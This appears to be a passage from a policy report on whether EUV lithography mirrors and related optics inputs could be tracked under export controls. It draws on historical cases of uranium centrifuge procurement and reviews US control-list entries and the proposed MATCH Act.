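After the first sale, ASML learns what happens to a lens mostly through its service engineers. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would ban sales of immersion scanners to China, and the Senate's version would also end servicing. @lithos_graphein argues that this would leave Chinese toolmakers free to take apart the whole fleet. The essay opposes the bill, but this point is persuasive, since nobody outside China would then have a routine reason to look inside the machines. Servicing does not guarantee detection, though. The reported upgrades took place while ASML could still maintain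 the scanners, and the public learned of them from a newspaper.

### Could the same happen with EUV mirrors?

China should have no comparable stock of used EUV mirrors, because ASML says it has never shipped an EUV machine there. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* reports that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC bought one, which remains in the Netherlands.

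In spring 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, asked ASML's leaders whether an EUV machine had reached China. ASML responded with a document, reviewed by Bloomberg, that listed 314 EUV machines in use and 26 retired, none of them in China. TechSpot reports that unnamed American officials also accused ASML of shipping EUV transport equipment and other components to Chinese customers, but declined to provide records. ASML denies the accusation. DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026) notes that the United States had voiced similar suspicions before, also without evidence.

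ASML's case is convincing for whole machines. An EUV scanner weighs about 180 tonnes, needs constant servicing and stays connected to ASML, which can detect when the link drops. ASML's chief executive said in an interview, reproduced in AIChief's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet no one is coming for us*, that every machine was either with a customer or had been dismantled and returned to the company. He repeated in December that ASML knows where each one is, according to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026).

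Mirrors are easier to lose track of than whole scanners. A large one weighs perhaps 60 kg and fits in a crate, and once removed from a scanner it has no connection to ASML. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* (Shah, Dey and Peverieri) quotes the company as saying it never shipped China any component specially designed for an EUV machine. That statement covers only ASML's own shipments, just as Zeiss's covered only its own lens sales. Somebody else could have shipped a part, which would also explain how the Shenzhen project got pieces of EUV machines to take apart.

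| Where the mirror is | Who probably holds it | Counted as part of an ASML machine? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In a working scanner | The chipmaker | Yes |
| In a retired scanner | ASML | Yes, until somebody removes it |
| Replaced during a repair | ASML, a supplier or the chipmaker | No |
| Rejected during manufacture | Zeiss | No |
| In Nikon's EUV1 or an American research tool | Nikon or a laboratory | No |

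Ownership is hardest to establish for replaced mirrors. A chipmaker normally owns the scanner it has bought, including the mirrors, but the service contract determines who keeps a part that ASML replaces. ASML has commercial reasons to want used optics back, since Zeiss or a coating company can repair some of them. The contracts are not public, so an inspector would need access to them to know whether ASML is entitled to those optics.

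The collector probably accounts for most of this traffic, because it sits next to the tin plasma and wears out first. Damaged mirrors can still have value, and optiX fab strips and recoats collectors as a business. A projection mirror with a ruined coating could still have a nearly perfect shape underneath, so someone would have to break the glass rather than just record it as scrap.

China has no known EUV scanners, so a used Zeiss EUV projection mirror there would have no innocent explanation, and a single confirmed sighting would justify an investigation. A used Zeiss lens in Shanghai is unremarkable, because China has a supply of replaced parts from its DUV scanners. Sightings of used mirrors would be less informative in Taiwan, South Korea or any other place with many EUV scanners, since the mirrors could be replaced parts from those machines.

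### How a small gap in the records adds up

In a hypothetical fleet of 300 scanners with 11 mirrors each, records that were wrong for 1 per cent of the 3,300 mirrors would leave 33 unaccounted for, as many as three scanners contain.

Most such gaps would be clerical. A mirror might be in the wrong warehouse, or someone might have destroyed it without filing the form. But inspectors would have to search for all 33 to find out whether a mirror was missing or only its paperwork.

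How useful the mirrors would be to a hidden programme depends on which ones go missing. A thief who could choose would take five complete sets of six projection mirrors, with three mirrors left over. If all 33 were worn collectors, the programme would get no projection optics. If the mirrors went missing at random, they would yield about one complete set on average, because some positions would turn up several times and others once or never. Even that estimate assumes that all 300 scanners are the same model.

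Repairs make the count harder every year. If each scanner had its collector replaced once a year, the records would gain 300 loose mirrors a year, each needing entries for its removal, shipment, repair, and return or destruction.

### Counting modules

Inspectors would do better to count sealed modules. Zeiss supplies a scanner's illuminator and projection optics as large assemblies, so 300 scanners contain 600 of these assemblies, plus 300 collectors. A 1 per cent gap would still equal three machines' worth of optics, but it is much less likely to arise because such large modules are hard to misplace. The projection optics of a High-NA scanner weigh about twelve tonnes.

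When a module leaves the factory, an inspector could record its serial number and fit a seal that nobody can open without leaving visible damage. On later visits, the inspector would read the number and check the seal. If the seal is intact, the mirrors are presumably still inside. Checking the mirrors one by one would mean opening a very clean vacuum system and risking an alignment accurate to nanometres, and no chipmaker would agree to that on a machine that runs day and night.

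Repairs still require breaking a module's seal. If only a few workshops did repairs, inspectors could limit their counts of individual mirrors to those workshops and Zeiss's own factory. The factory would have to be included because rejected mirrors never enter a sealed module.

A hidden programme would also want modules most. The projection lens of a DUV scanner is a single assembly, so a buyer gets all its glass elements already aligned. Yuliangsheng could design a machine around such a lens. The EUV equivalent is a complete set of projection optics in its frame, and the loss of one would be obvious.

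### What a single mirror is good for

A loose mirror is much harder to use in a new scanner. Designers calculate the shapes of all six projection mirrors together, so that each one corrects blur left by the others. If a salvaged mirror's shape differed by 1 micrometre rms from the one a new design required, the error would be 20,000 times the production tolerance.

Its coating would be wrong too, because the layers are graded for the angles at which light strikes each spot in the original machine. If light arrived at 15 degrees at a spot coated for 6 degrees, the spot would reflect best at about 13.1 nm and poorly at 13.5 nm, the wavelength the rest of the scanner uses.

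A state could strip the coating from a Zeiss mirror and reshape the glass. Removing a micrometre with an ion beam would take roughly ten days at typical rates. But the state would still need the measuring instrument and coating skills required to make its own mirror, so it would save little more than the price of the glass. It could instead copy ASML's layout, but that would require a complete set of mirrors from one scanner model and the skill to align them.

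Tom's Hardware goes further and says it is impossible to build an EUV scanner from spare or scrap parts, or to reverse engineer one from its components. That is probably right for a machine made entirely of scrap, but it is less reassuring if a state can make every part except good mirrors.

In *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) ask how much China could gain from a whole scanner, a subsystem or only some components. Even one mirror could be useful as a test object, because an undamaged Zeiss projection mirror is more accurate than anything a new workshop could make. The workshop could measure the mirror, subtract the smooth curve that best fits the measurements, and treat most of the remaining bumps as errors in its own instrument. This method would miss broad errors, which the fitted curve would absorb,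 and it would work only if the workshop held the mirror the way the scanner does. It would still be useful, because instrument errors are among the hardest problems in making EUV mirrors. Inspectors who tolerated a 1 per cent gap in their records would not notice that one mirror was missing.

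## How purchases of uranium centrifuge parts were tracked

Governments have watched for purchases of uranium centrifuge parts since the 1970s, but nobody has yet tracked EUV mirrors under an arms-control agreement. Declassified files on the centrifuge purchases show which orders officials noticed, how long they took to act and what the buyers received in the meantime.

### Why centrifuges need special parts

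Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and a bomb needs a far higher share. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning uranium gas in a thin-walled tube called a rotor. The heavier isotope collects near the wall, which leaves the gas in the middle richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so an enrichment plant needs thousands.

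A centrifuge works better the faster its wall moves, until the wall tears. The stress in a thin spinning tube is ρv², where ρ is the density of the material and v the speed of the wall. The highest possible speed is therefore

v = √(σ / ρ),

where σ is the strength of the material. Typical values give these limits:

| Rotor material | Strength (megapascals) | Density (kg/m³) | Highest wall speed |
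| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary steel | 350 | 7,850 | about 210 m/s |
| High-strength aluminium | 500 | 2,800 | about 420 m/s |
| Maraging steel | 2,400 | 8,100 | about 540 m/s |
| Carbon fibre composite | 1,500 | 1,600 | about 970 m/s |

Maraging steel is a nickel alloy steel that becomes extremely strong after heat treatment. According to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*, Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, has aluminium rotors and maraging steel bellows, which are thin flexible joints between sections of the rotor. The IR-1's design came from Pakistan.

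A rotor 10 cm across with a wall speed of 350 m/s turns about 1,100 times a second. Its motor needs current that alternates at about the same rate. Mains electricity alternates only 50 or 60 times a second, so the plant needs frequency converters (called inverters in older documents). Ring magnets steady the top of the rotor without touching it. Vacuum pumps and valves keep air away from the rotor, because air would slow and heat it.

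Nearly all of these goods have other uses, which made the orders hard to interpret.

### Pakistan's inverters

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor of Urenco, an enrichment company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. He had 16 days of unsupervised access to German centrifuge designs while translating them into Dutch. Carnegie Endowment (2005) dates Pakistan's first purchases to August 1975, when a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium contacted a Dutch company about inverters.

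Officials noticed Pakistan's interest in inverters within weeks. According to a British file summarised in *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023), Dutch officials discussed a Pakistani approach to Emerson, an American company with a British factory, alongside a Urenco security meeting in October 1975. The British had already taken some action in September, and their Dutch and German colleagues proposed nothing more. The inverter was an unclassified model, inverters had many non-nuclear uses, and nobody yet regarded Pakistan as a sensitive country.

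By 1976 the British suspected that Emerson's inverters were for centrifuges, although the stated customer was an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. They let the deal go ahead because they could find no law that allowed them to stop it. They did not explain this to Washington until March 1978, after Pakistan had asked Emerson for more inverters. Locke (1978), in *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*, told the British that the United States had no information about Pakistani work on centrifuges.

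The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a club of exporting states, already had a "trigger list" of goods that members would export only under international inspection. But the list covered only specifically nuclear equipment, so it left out inverters (National Security Archive, 2011). Britain began requiring licences for inverters on 9 November 1978. According to Hansard (1979), the rule covered those with an output of 600 to 2,000 cycles a second, a range that suits centrifuge motors well.

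That was three years after the first warning. Frank Allaun, a member of parliament, said a third of the order had already left for Pakistan. The minister's reply did not address the claim.

The inverters that Pakistan did receive made later orders less necessary. According to another British file, summarised in *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023), the buyer already had similar inverters, engineers trained to repair them and full information about their design. An ordinary electronics company could make copies. When a state can copy a part, the first purchase may be the only warning, and officials had not acted on it in this case.

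### Tubes, bellows and steel

Pakistan also bought about 6,500 tubes of a special hard steel from the Netherlands. *The Khan Affair* (US Embassy in The Hague, 1980) reports that the supplier, Van Doorne Transmissie, kept exporting them despite oral and written warnings from the Dutch government. The sales ended after customs officers in Amsterdam found that the shipping papers did not match the contents of the cases. Steel tubing did not generally need a licence, and the company's manager said that anyone could order such tubes anywhere. The public learned the company's name in 1980 from a law student's article in a university newspaper.

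Dutch officials told the US Embassy in The Hague that other Dutch firms had received enquiries about rotor discs, end pieces, vacuum valves and pumps in late 1976 and early 1977. An innocent explanation is much harder to find for buying a rotor disc than for buying a pump. Someone who saw all the enquiries could tell that the parts were for a centrifuge, but each company saw only the enquiries it received.

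From November 1978 the United States tried to stop nuclear-related sales to Pakistan one at a time. By August 1981 it had sent other governments about 300 demarches (formal diplomatic requests) to block them. American officials judged the campaign relatively successful against uranium enrichment. It stopped rotors from Switzerland and further bellows from France, but 1,000 French bellows had already got through, and West Germany acted only after repeated pressure. The United States aimed to delay Pakistan by forcing it to make the parts itself, which it lacked the engineers to do well.

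According to the National Security Archive, the Carter administration knew that export controls alone could not disrupt Pakistan's purchases enough. It also tried diplomatic pressure and inducements, but Pakistan still built its enrichment plant.

Even a clear warning did not always lead to action. Trial exhibits in the Wilson Center Digital Archive show that an American steelmaker, Carpenter Technology, applied in December 1986 for a licence to export about 25 tonnes of maraging steel for roughly $260,000. According to National Security Archive (2013), the buyer, Arshad Pervez, tried to bribe a customs official, and American officers arrested him in July 1987. Pakistan's president said the steel had "20 or more" uses, but an American diplomat told him that this grade's only apparent use was in centrifuges. The Reagan administration kept sending Pakistan aid because it needed the country's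 help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

Maraging steel tubes were under international control, but the rules were weaker for the raw bars that Pervez wanted, which needed a licence only if the exporter had reason to know that they were for enrichment. A more recent Dutch case also involved unfinished parts. Arms Control Wonk's *Slebos Bottom Bearing Preforms* (2006) reports that the businessman Henk Slebos sent 10,000 partly made centrifuge bearings to Pakistan in 2001. A court convicted him over other exports but acquitted him on that charge.

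### Khan's sales to Iran and Libya

Khan later used his buying network to sell to other countries. Iran began buying from it in 1987, but the public did not learn of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz until an exile group revealed it in August 2002. As with the Shenzhen prototype, people exposed the project before any public record of purchases did.

Libya received its first 20 assembled centrifuges in 1997. In 2003, authorities in the Italian port of Taranto seized five containers of centrifuge parts from a German-owned ship, the BBC China (Mishra, 2006). The parts came from a Malaysian factory and had travelled through Dubai.

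The Khan network spread its orders so that no supplier saw the whole machine. Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* reports that the Malaysian factory supplied no more than about 15 per cent of the components Libya needed. Workshops in Turkey imported smaller parts, assembled them into motors and frequency converters, and sent these to Dubai under false end-user certificates. A European supplier might therefore have seen only an order for electronics from a Turkish workshop.

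Front companies also hide the buyer, but they leave traces in trade records. C4ADS's *Trick of the Trade* (2020) searched millions of these records and found 46 organisations at high risk of buying illicitly for Pakistan's nuclear programme. None was among the more than 100 that governments had already listed. The search did not prove that the 46 had bought illicitly, and it came more than forty years after the first inverter order, but it shows that many records together can reveal a pattern when no single sale looks suspicious.

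Intelligence agencies had noticed the network long before the seizure. American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan so they could keep watching him. The Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* reports that Khan's network sold a set of plans at least 18 months after American and British agencies concluded that he was running a smuggling ring and identified Libya as a suspected customer. Watching can reveal more suppliers and customers, but the sales continue in the meantime. Inspectors who spotted a suspicious order for EUV mirrors would also have to choose between intervening and watching to learn more.

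### Iraq before 1991

Tracking failed worse with Iraq's secret programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had spent years separating uranium isotopes with large electromagnets, a method that the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned. Analysts had been looking for centrifuge parts, which this method did not use. Iraq was also working on centrifuges, with help from German engineers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had missed both efforts because it inspected only the sites that Iraq declared.

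Inspectors who watched only for copies of ASML's scanner could make the same mistake.

The failure led to most of the modern system of export controls and inspections. The NSG adopted a list of dual-use goods in 1992, fourteen years after Britain first asked for one, and the IAEA approved stronger inspection rules in 1997.

### The aluminium tubes of 2001

Ten years after the war, American agencies made the opposite error. In early 2001 they learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes from Hong Kong, The New York Times reported. The alloy was strong enough for centrifuge rotors. In November the Defense Intelligence Agency (2001) judged the specifications consistent with Iraq's earlier rotor designs, but acknowledged that the tubes might be for rockets.

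The CIA was more certain. According to a later Senate report quoted in Leading to War, the agency said the tubes had little use except in uranium enrichment and matched a published centrifuge design from the 1950s. It also thought their specifications exceeded what an ordinary rocket needed.

Specialists at the US Department of Energy, who knew centrifuges best, disagreed. The tubes' dimensions and number did not match what they would expect for rotors. The tubes closely resembled those Iraq had used for rocket casings, of which it had declared more than 65,000 in 1996. The IAEA also thought rockets were the more likely use, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003). The Washington Post (2003) reported that the tubes were 81 mm across, a perfect fit for an existing Iraqi rocket, and that some bore an inscription containing the word "rocket".

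The specialists were right. In 2005, after the United States had invaded Iraq, a presidential commission concluded that most agencies had wrongly taken the tubes for centrifuge parts (reproduced in OnTheIssues, 2005). Those agencies had based their judgement about Iraq's whole nuclear programme mainly on that interpretation.

A simple rule explains much of the error. The odds that an order is for centrifuges rather than rockets change as follows:

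odds after seeing the order = odds before × P(order | centrifuges) / P(order | rockets),

where P(order | centrifuges) is the chance of seeing such an order if the buyer is building centrifuges. Strong aluminium barely changes the odds, since both programmes would want it. A diameter that exactly matches a known rocket lowers them. The tight tolerances could have raised them, but only if rocket makers never asked for such accuracy, and the analysts were wrong about that.

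Analysts who already believe in a hidden programme will find it easy to read an ambiguous order as proof. Even the US Energy Department accepted that Iraq was trying to revive its nuclear programme, according to an archive note on the department's *Iraq* (2002).

Tracking did detect a real violation. UN sanctions banned Iraq from buying the tubes for any purpose, and agencies noticed the attempt within about a year, but they misjudged what the tubes were for. An agreement on scanners would have the same difficulty with low-expansion glass, because an undeclared purchase could break the rules and still be for a telescope.

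### Lists and reports

The NSG now keeps two lists, one for equipment designed for nuclear use and one for dual-use goods such as maraging steel, carbon fibre and frequency converters. Technical thresholds exclude most ordinary goods, but the entry for high-strength aluminium covers tubes more than 75 mm wide, which includes 81 mm rocket tubes as well as tubes for centrifuge rotors. Each member issues its own licences and tells the others when it refuses one, so that a rejected buyer cannot simply try the next country.

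The Additional Protocol, a set of inspection rules from 1997, requires states that have accepted it to tell the IAEA about every export of equipment listed in its Annex II. They must report the quantity, the date and where the buyer intends to use the equipment. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm the details. Reports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter, so the IAEA might learn of an export five months after it happened.

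Annex II is based on the list of specifically nuclear equipment, so it includes finished rotors and bellows but leaves out general dual-use goods. Pervez's bars of raw steel would therefore not appear in the reports. Enquiries, refused orders and domestic sales would not appear either. These omissions are serious because a refused order can be as good a warning as a completed one.

The IAEA has tried to fill part of the gap with an outreach programme to collect trade data, the subject of a talk listed on Georgia Tech's *Matti Tarvainen* page. Companies can volunteer information about suspicious enquiries, including those they turned down. The information is confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how often it has exposed anything.

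Reports on exports also become less useful once a state makes its own parts. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran therefore let inspectors monitor production of rotors and bellows inside the country. Iran later ended that monitoring, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. *Non-proliferation*, the United Nations transcript of a Security Council meeting in mid-2026, records that the IAEA no longer knows how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran has made and does not expect to recover that knowledge.

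### Iran's procurement channel

The closest precedent for a register of permitted purchases is the "procurement channel" set up under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, a state could allow a sale of listed nuclear or dual-use goods to Iran only if the Council approved it in advance. States submitted proposals through the channel and the Council decided case by case (United Nations, 2017), after a working group of the deal's members had reviewed them.

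This arrangement removed much of the need to guess a buyer's purpose. If inspectors found an unapproved frequency converter in Iran, the sale was a violation even if the converter was used in a textile mill.

The channel handled very little trade. *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* (Institute for Science and International Security) gives a count of 16 proposals by mid-June 2017, about a year and a half after the channel opened. *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Frazier, 2024) gives a total of 52 from five countries. The Council approved 37 and rejected 5, and the applicants withdrew 10. A decision took 50 days on average. No proposals arrived in 2024 up to mid-December, and the working group had held 99 meetings by May 2025, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025).

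The count is probably low partly because the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions that frightened off lawful sellers. But the count alone cannot show whether Iran was buying little or buying outside the channel. It is also weak evidence of how such a channel would cope with a busy industry, because officials could closely study five or six cases a year but not thousands of orders for optical equipment.

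The resolution's legal status is now disputed. In 2025 France, Germany and Britain triggered its "snapback" clause, which restores the older UN sanctions on Iran unless the Council votes to keep them suspended. As Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) explains, the three countries and their allies say those sanctions are back in force and most of the resolution survives. China, Russia and Iran say the three had no right to use the clause and the whole resolution expired on 18 October 2025. Under either view, the procurement channel no longer has a role, because it has either expired or been replaced by the older bans.

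The dispute has also disrupted monitoring of those bans. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to let UN experts keep monitoring the sanctions, according to *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Gulf News, 2026). Two weeks later, Massoud reported that the United States wanted a new body to do the work (*US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

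### How far the comparison holds

Some scholars doubt that tracking purchases ever worked well. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp, a physicist at MIT, examined 21 centrifuge programmes. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) argues that nearly all states can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s, even without imports that others could control. Kemp was writing mainly about preventing a bomb, and the American campaign against Pakistan did at least cause delays. But his argument is a bigger problem for detecting programmes through purchases than for export bans. A ban can still slow a state that has to make poor parts at home, but tracking purchases gives no warning if the state orders nothing.

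EUV optics are a better candidate for tracking than centrifuge parts. A state with crude centrifuges can still enrich uranium by building more of them, but building more scanners cannot make up for misshapen mirrors. EUV mirrors also have far fewer sellers. In 1978 British officials listed countries that could or might make inverters, including Spain, Brazil and China, whereas Zeiss, Zygo and Nikon are almost the only known makers of good EUV projection mirrors.

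The small number of parts, however, makes scanner purchases harder to catch. Centrifuge programmes ordered 6,500 tubes, 10,000 bearings, or what analysts took to be enough aluminium for 60,000 rotors, often in repeated shipments that gave customs officers several chances to find them. A scanner programme might need only a few hundred projection mirrors, or even a dozen, so missing one crate could matter much more.

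The buyers differ even more than the goods. American officials designed their campaign around Pakistan's shortage of engineers. China, the most likely builder of an independent EUV scanner, has its own optics industry, and forcing it to manufacture parts at home would speed up work it is already doing. Still, Pakistan needed only one delivery of inverters and some trained engineers before it could have copies made, and China's laboratories could learn in the same way from a single good mirror or measuring instrument.

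Besides tracking purchases, nuclear inspectors can account for uranium by weight and wipe surfaces to find enriched particles. A mirror workshop leaves no such trace, and from outside it may look like any other optics laboratory.

No treaty yet requires anyone to report sales of EUV optics. A company that notices a strange order may have to apply for an export licence, but no international inspectorate exists to receive a report. If states create one, it should not depend on the Security Council, because China could veto the renewal of the inspectorate's mandate.

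## Which purchases of EUV optics inputs leave a record

A sale of optical equipment can leave a record in the seller's order book, a customs declaration and an export licence application. The application is the most useful of the three because an official reads it and asks what the buyer wants the goods for. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a guide from the think tank IAPS, describes three reasons an American exporter may need a licence: the goods are on a control list, the buyer is on a blacklist, or the goods are for a restricted purpose such as developing chipmaking equipment.

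Each application goes to the seller's own government, so no official sees them all. German officials see those from Zeiss and Schott, American officials see those from Corning and Zygo, and Japanese officials see those from Nikon and AGC.

The control lists are similar because much of their wording comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021), the American export-control agency, revised its entries for chipmaking equipment and optics to follow Wassenaar decisions. The European Union uses the same numbering, so 2B002 refers to optical finishing machines on both lists. Newer controls differ more. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) added chipmaking tools to the US list before Wassenaar agreed to them, and IAPS points out that Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member.

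### Finished mirrors and mask blanks

The US list covers EUV mirrors as scanner parts under entry 3B001, which covers chipmaking equipment and any components "specially designed" for it. The wording for scanners in an older copy of the list, Westcon-Comstor's *Annex A*, includes any machine whose light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nm. The current list in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, refers exporters of lithography mirrors to 3B001.

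This wording is useful because it covers mirrors for any manufacturer's scanner, including those for a new Chinese machine and spares for one of ASML's. It would also cover mirrors for the 11.2 nm design, which uses ruthenium and beryllium coatings.

Whether an export needs a licence depends on its destination. For scanners, the eCFR requires one for Macau and a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. A trading company elsewhere might be able to buy an American-made mirror without a licence. It would need a licence to send the mirror on to China, but a smuggler would not apply for one.

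Mask blanks are controlled separately, under paragraph 3B001.j, and need a licence for more destinations. An undeclared scanner cannot print anything without masks, so orders for blanks could also be a warning sign. But the paragraph covers only blanks that are coated with molybdenum and silicon and comply with the SEMI P37 standard, so it would not cover a blank coated for 11.2 nm light. Governments could extend it to such blanks by no longer naming the coating materials.

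A foreign company that coats a customer's mirror exports a finished lithography component when it sends the mirror back, so 3B001 should apply. But the company might not apply for a licence until the mirror is ready to ship, and developing the coating recipe before then can take up to two years.

### Finishing machines, coating machines and instruments

Entry 2B002 covers computer-controlled machines that finish aspheric optics with an ion beam, a magnetic slurry or one of three other methods. The machine must be able to finish the shape to within 1 micrometre of the design and the roughness to below 100 nm. These limits are very loose by EUV standards, so the entry also covers machines that make much more ordinary optics.

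The machine must also move along at least four axes at once. This condition would exclude the three-axis ion beam machine that researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology considered for finishing curved mirrors.

Coating machines are even less likely to need a licence under a listed entry. Entry 2B005 covers sputtering machines that can deposit at least 15 micrometres an hour, fast enough to finish an EUV coating in 84 seconds. Livermore's machine took up to an hour, because accuracy matters far more than speed. Electron-beam evaporators, the other common type, are covered only if they have a power of at least 80 kilowatts and special control systems. An exporter who knew that a slow, precise coater was for a scanner programme might still need a licence, but a buyer could say it was for telescope mirrors.

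Several entries cover measuring instruments. Entry 2B006 includes lasers that measure distance with a resolution of 0.2 nm and equipment that detects roughness of 0.5 nm from scattered light. Entry 6A004 includes wavefront sensors that take at least 1,000 frames a second, but an interferometer for mirrors can work much more slowly. Category 6B has long included instruments that measure the shape of curved optics with an accuracy of 2 nm or better. A good commercial interferometer for aspheres would therefore probably need a licence, but a laboratory that built its own from lasers, cameras and vacuum parts might not need a licence for any of them.

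### Low-expansion glass

The US list mentions low thermal expansion in its entry for large finished aspheres. Under 6A004, an aspheric optic needs a licence if it is more than 400 mm across, has a roughness below 1 nm and expands by less than 3,000 ppb/K. Ordinary fused silica, at about 500 ppb/K, passes that last test easily, so it does not distinguish EUV glass from anything else. The size limit would exclude every mirror in the full-size projection system that the Changchun institute designed in 2015. (If an exporter knew that they were for lithography, 3B001 would apply instead.)

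A raw blank is not yet an asphere, and it is hard to call it specially designed for a scanner until somebody cuts it to the shape of a particular mirror. The table of coating processes that accompanies 2B005 names low-expansion glass, but only as a surface to be coated. The entry for optical materials has traditionally covered infrared materials, blanks of beryllium or silicon carbide, and unusually pure glass, but not glass chosen for its low expansion. An ordinary ULE or Zerodur blank therefore probably needs no licence unless the buyer or the purpose is restricted. However, 6A004 covers raw mirror blanks that are qualified for use in space, so a satellite maker might need a licence for a block of glass that a scanner builder could buy without one.

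### What customs data can add

Customs declarations cover goods that need no licence, but describe them crudely. Most countries classify imports and exports with the Harmonized System, an international set of six-digit codes.

| Input | Most relevant US entry | Goods in the same customs heading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-expansion glass blank | probably none, unless space-qualified | glass for signal lamps |
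| Coating machine | 2B005, but only for fast machines | machines with no heading of their own |
| Finishing machine (ion beam) | 2B002, with four or more axes | laser cutters |
| Interferometer | 6B, or 2B006 for some types | other optical measuring instruments |
| Mirror sent back after coating | 3B001 | prisms and spectacle lenses |
| Finished EUV mirror | 3B001 | prisms and spectacle lenses, or other chip-equipment parts |

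None of these codes separates EUV mirrors from ordinary optics. Price and weight help a little, since few crates of optical parts hold a single, very expensive 60 kg piece, but a smuggler can lie about both. Countries can add their own digits to the six-digit codes, and an agreement could require a separate code for EUV optics. That code would identify honest traders' shipments in customs records, and if customs officers caught a dishonest trader, they would have a specific false declaration to prosecute.

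### Gaps between national rules

Goods on a control list can still reach a Chinese scanner project if another country has weaker rules. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to a congressional committee in November 2025, reported that the United States had blacklisted most Chinese makers of chip equipment, which cut them off from American components, but that its allies had not. The allies restricted only components specially designed for tools that they barred from all of China.

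EUV scanners are such tools, so EUV mirrors are restricted. General-purpose interferometers, coating machines and blocks of glass usually are not. A Chinese scanner maker that could not buy an instrument from an American supplier might therefore get a similar one from Japan or Europe, unless another rule applied. McGuire says toolmakers often design their machines to accept parts from several vendors, which makes switching easier.

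Since 2024, an American rule has covered certain foreign-made tools that contain any American content, or even a chip made with American equipment. But it exempts 33 allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. McGuire recommended suspending the exemption until those countries matched the American controls.

Germany matters more for optics than either of those two. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) urges the United States to add Germany to the group of allies that coordinates chip controls, because Germany controls the supply of optical systems. If Germany kept separate records, inspectors would miss sales by Zeiss, Schott and optiX fab.

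Blacklists also fail when the buyer uses another name. McGuire says a company called GTX Semiconductor was created to get around restrictions on its parent organisation. IAPS describes sprawling networks of companies affiliated with Huawei. McGuire prefers country-wide controls because the identity of the Chinese buyer matters less under them.

A buyer can also split an order between countries. In April 2026 the American Enterprise Institute considered whether China could smuggle in a lithography machine by buying the components separately through other countries. It called this a real risk, but thought governments should control whole machines first and leave components to later legislation, because assembling a scanner is much harder than buying one. Controlling whole machines first makes sense for DUV machines that China can still buy whole, but for an undeclared EUV programme components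 should come first, because ASML will not sell it a whole machine and it would have to buy components instead.

After a sale, officials can check whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. According to IAPS, they need the state's permission to do this in China. When a member of the public warned in 2023 that Chinese factories might resell equipment, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that such transfers already needed authorisation and that exporters typically had staff on site. The Bureau also requires Chinese import certificates for certain licences. These safeguards suit a chip factory full of foreign machines, but a polishing workshop may have no foreign staff, and a certificate offers little assurance if the government issuing it runs the hidden programme.

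### What the MATCH Act would change

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would close several of these gaps for the United States. The version introduced in the House in April covers chipmaking equipment and components that China and certain other countries cannot yet mass-produce to the market leader's standard. It presumes that everything in 3B001 qualifies, including EUV mirrors and mask blanks.

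American agencies would have 60 days to draw up a list of such equipment. Allied suppliers would then have 150 days to adopt matching controls, which could be extended once by 90 days. If any supplier did not, the United States would extend its own controls to that supplier's exports. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names ASML, Nikon and Canon as the main targets. Nikon's inclusion matters here because it is one of the few companies that have made good EUV projection mirrors.

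Another provision could matter more for optics. The bill would block almost any item under US jurisdiction from going to a facility that belongs to a Chinese developer of chipmaking equipment, whether or not the item is on a control list. That could stop shipments of a coating machine too slow to be covered by 2B005 or a finishing machine with only three axes. Jurisdiction would be easier to establish for a Japanese interferometer, which contains chips that the bill presumes depend on American technology, than for a German glass blank, which contains none. For the glass, the United States would have to show that American technology, software or machines had helped to make it.

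The MATCH Act is meant to stop sales, and it does not require companies to report enquiries or refused orders. A strict ban could even reduce the information that officials receive, since a buyer who expects a refusal has no reason to apply. The version introduced in the House would also expire after five years, although ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the bill as making controls nearly permanent because an administration could no longer change them as it pleased.

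The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). In July, lawmakers moved to put three measures on exports to China into the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, quoting Politico).

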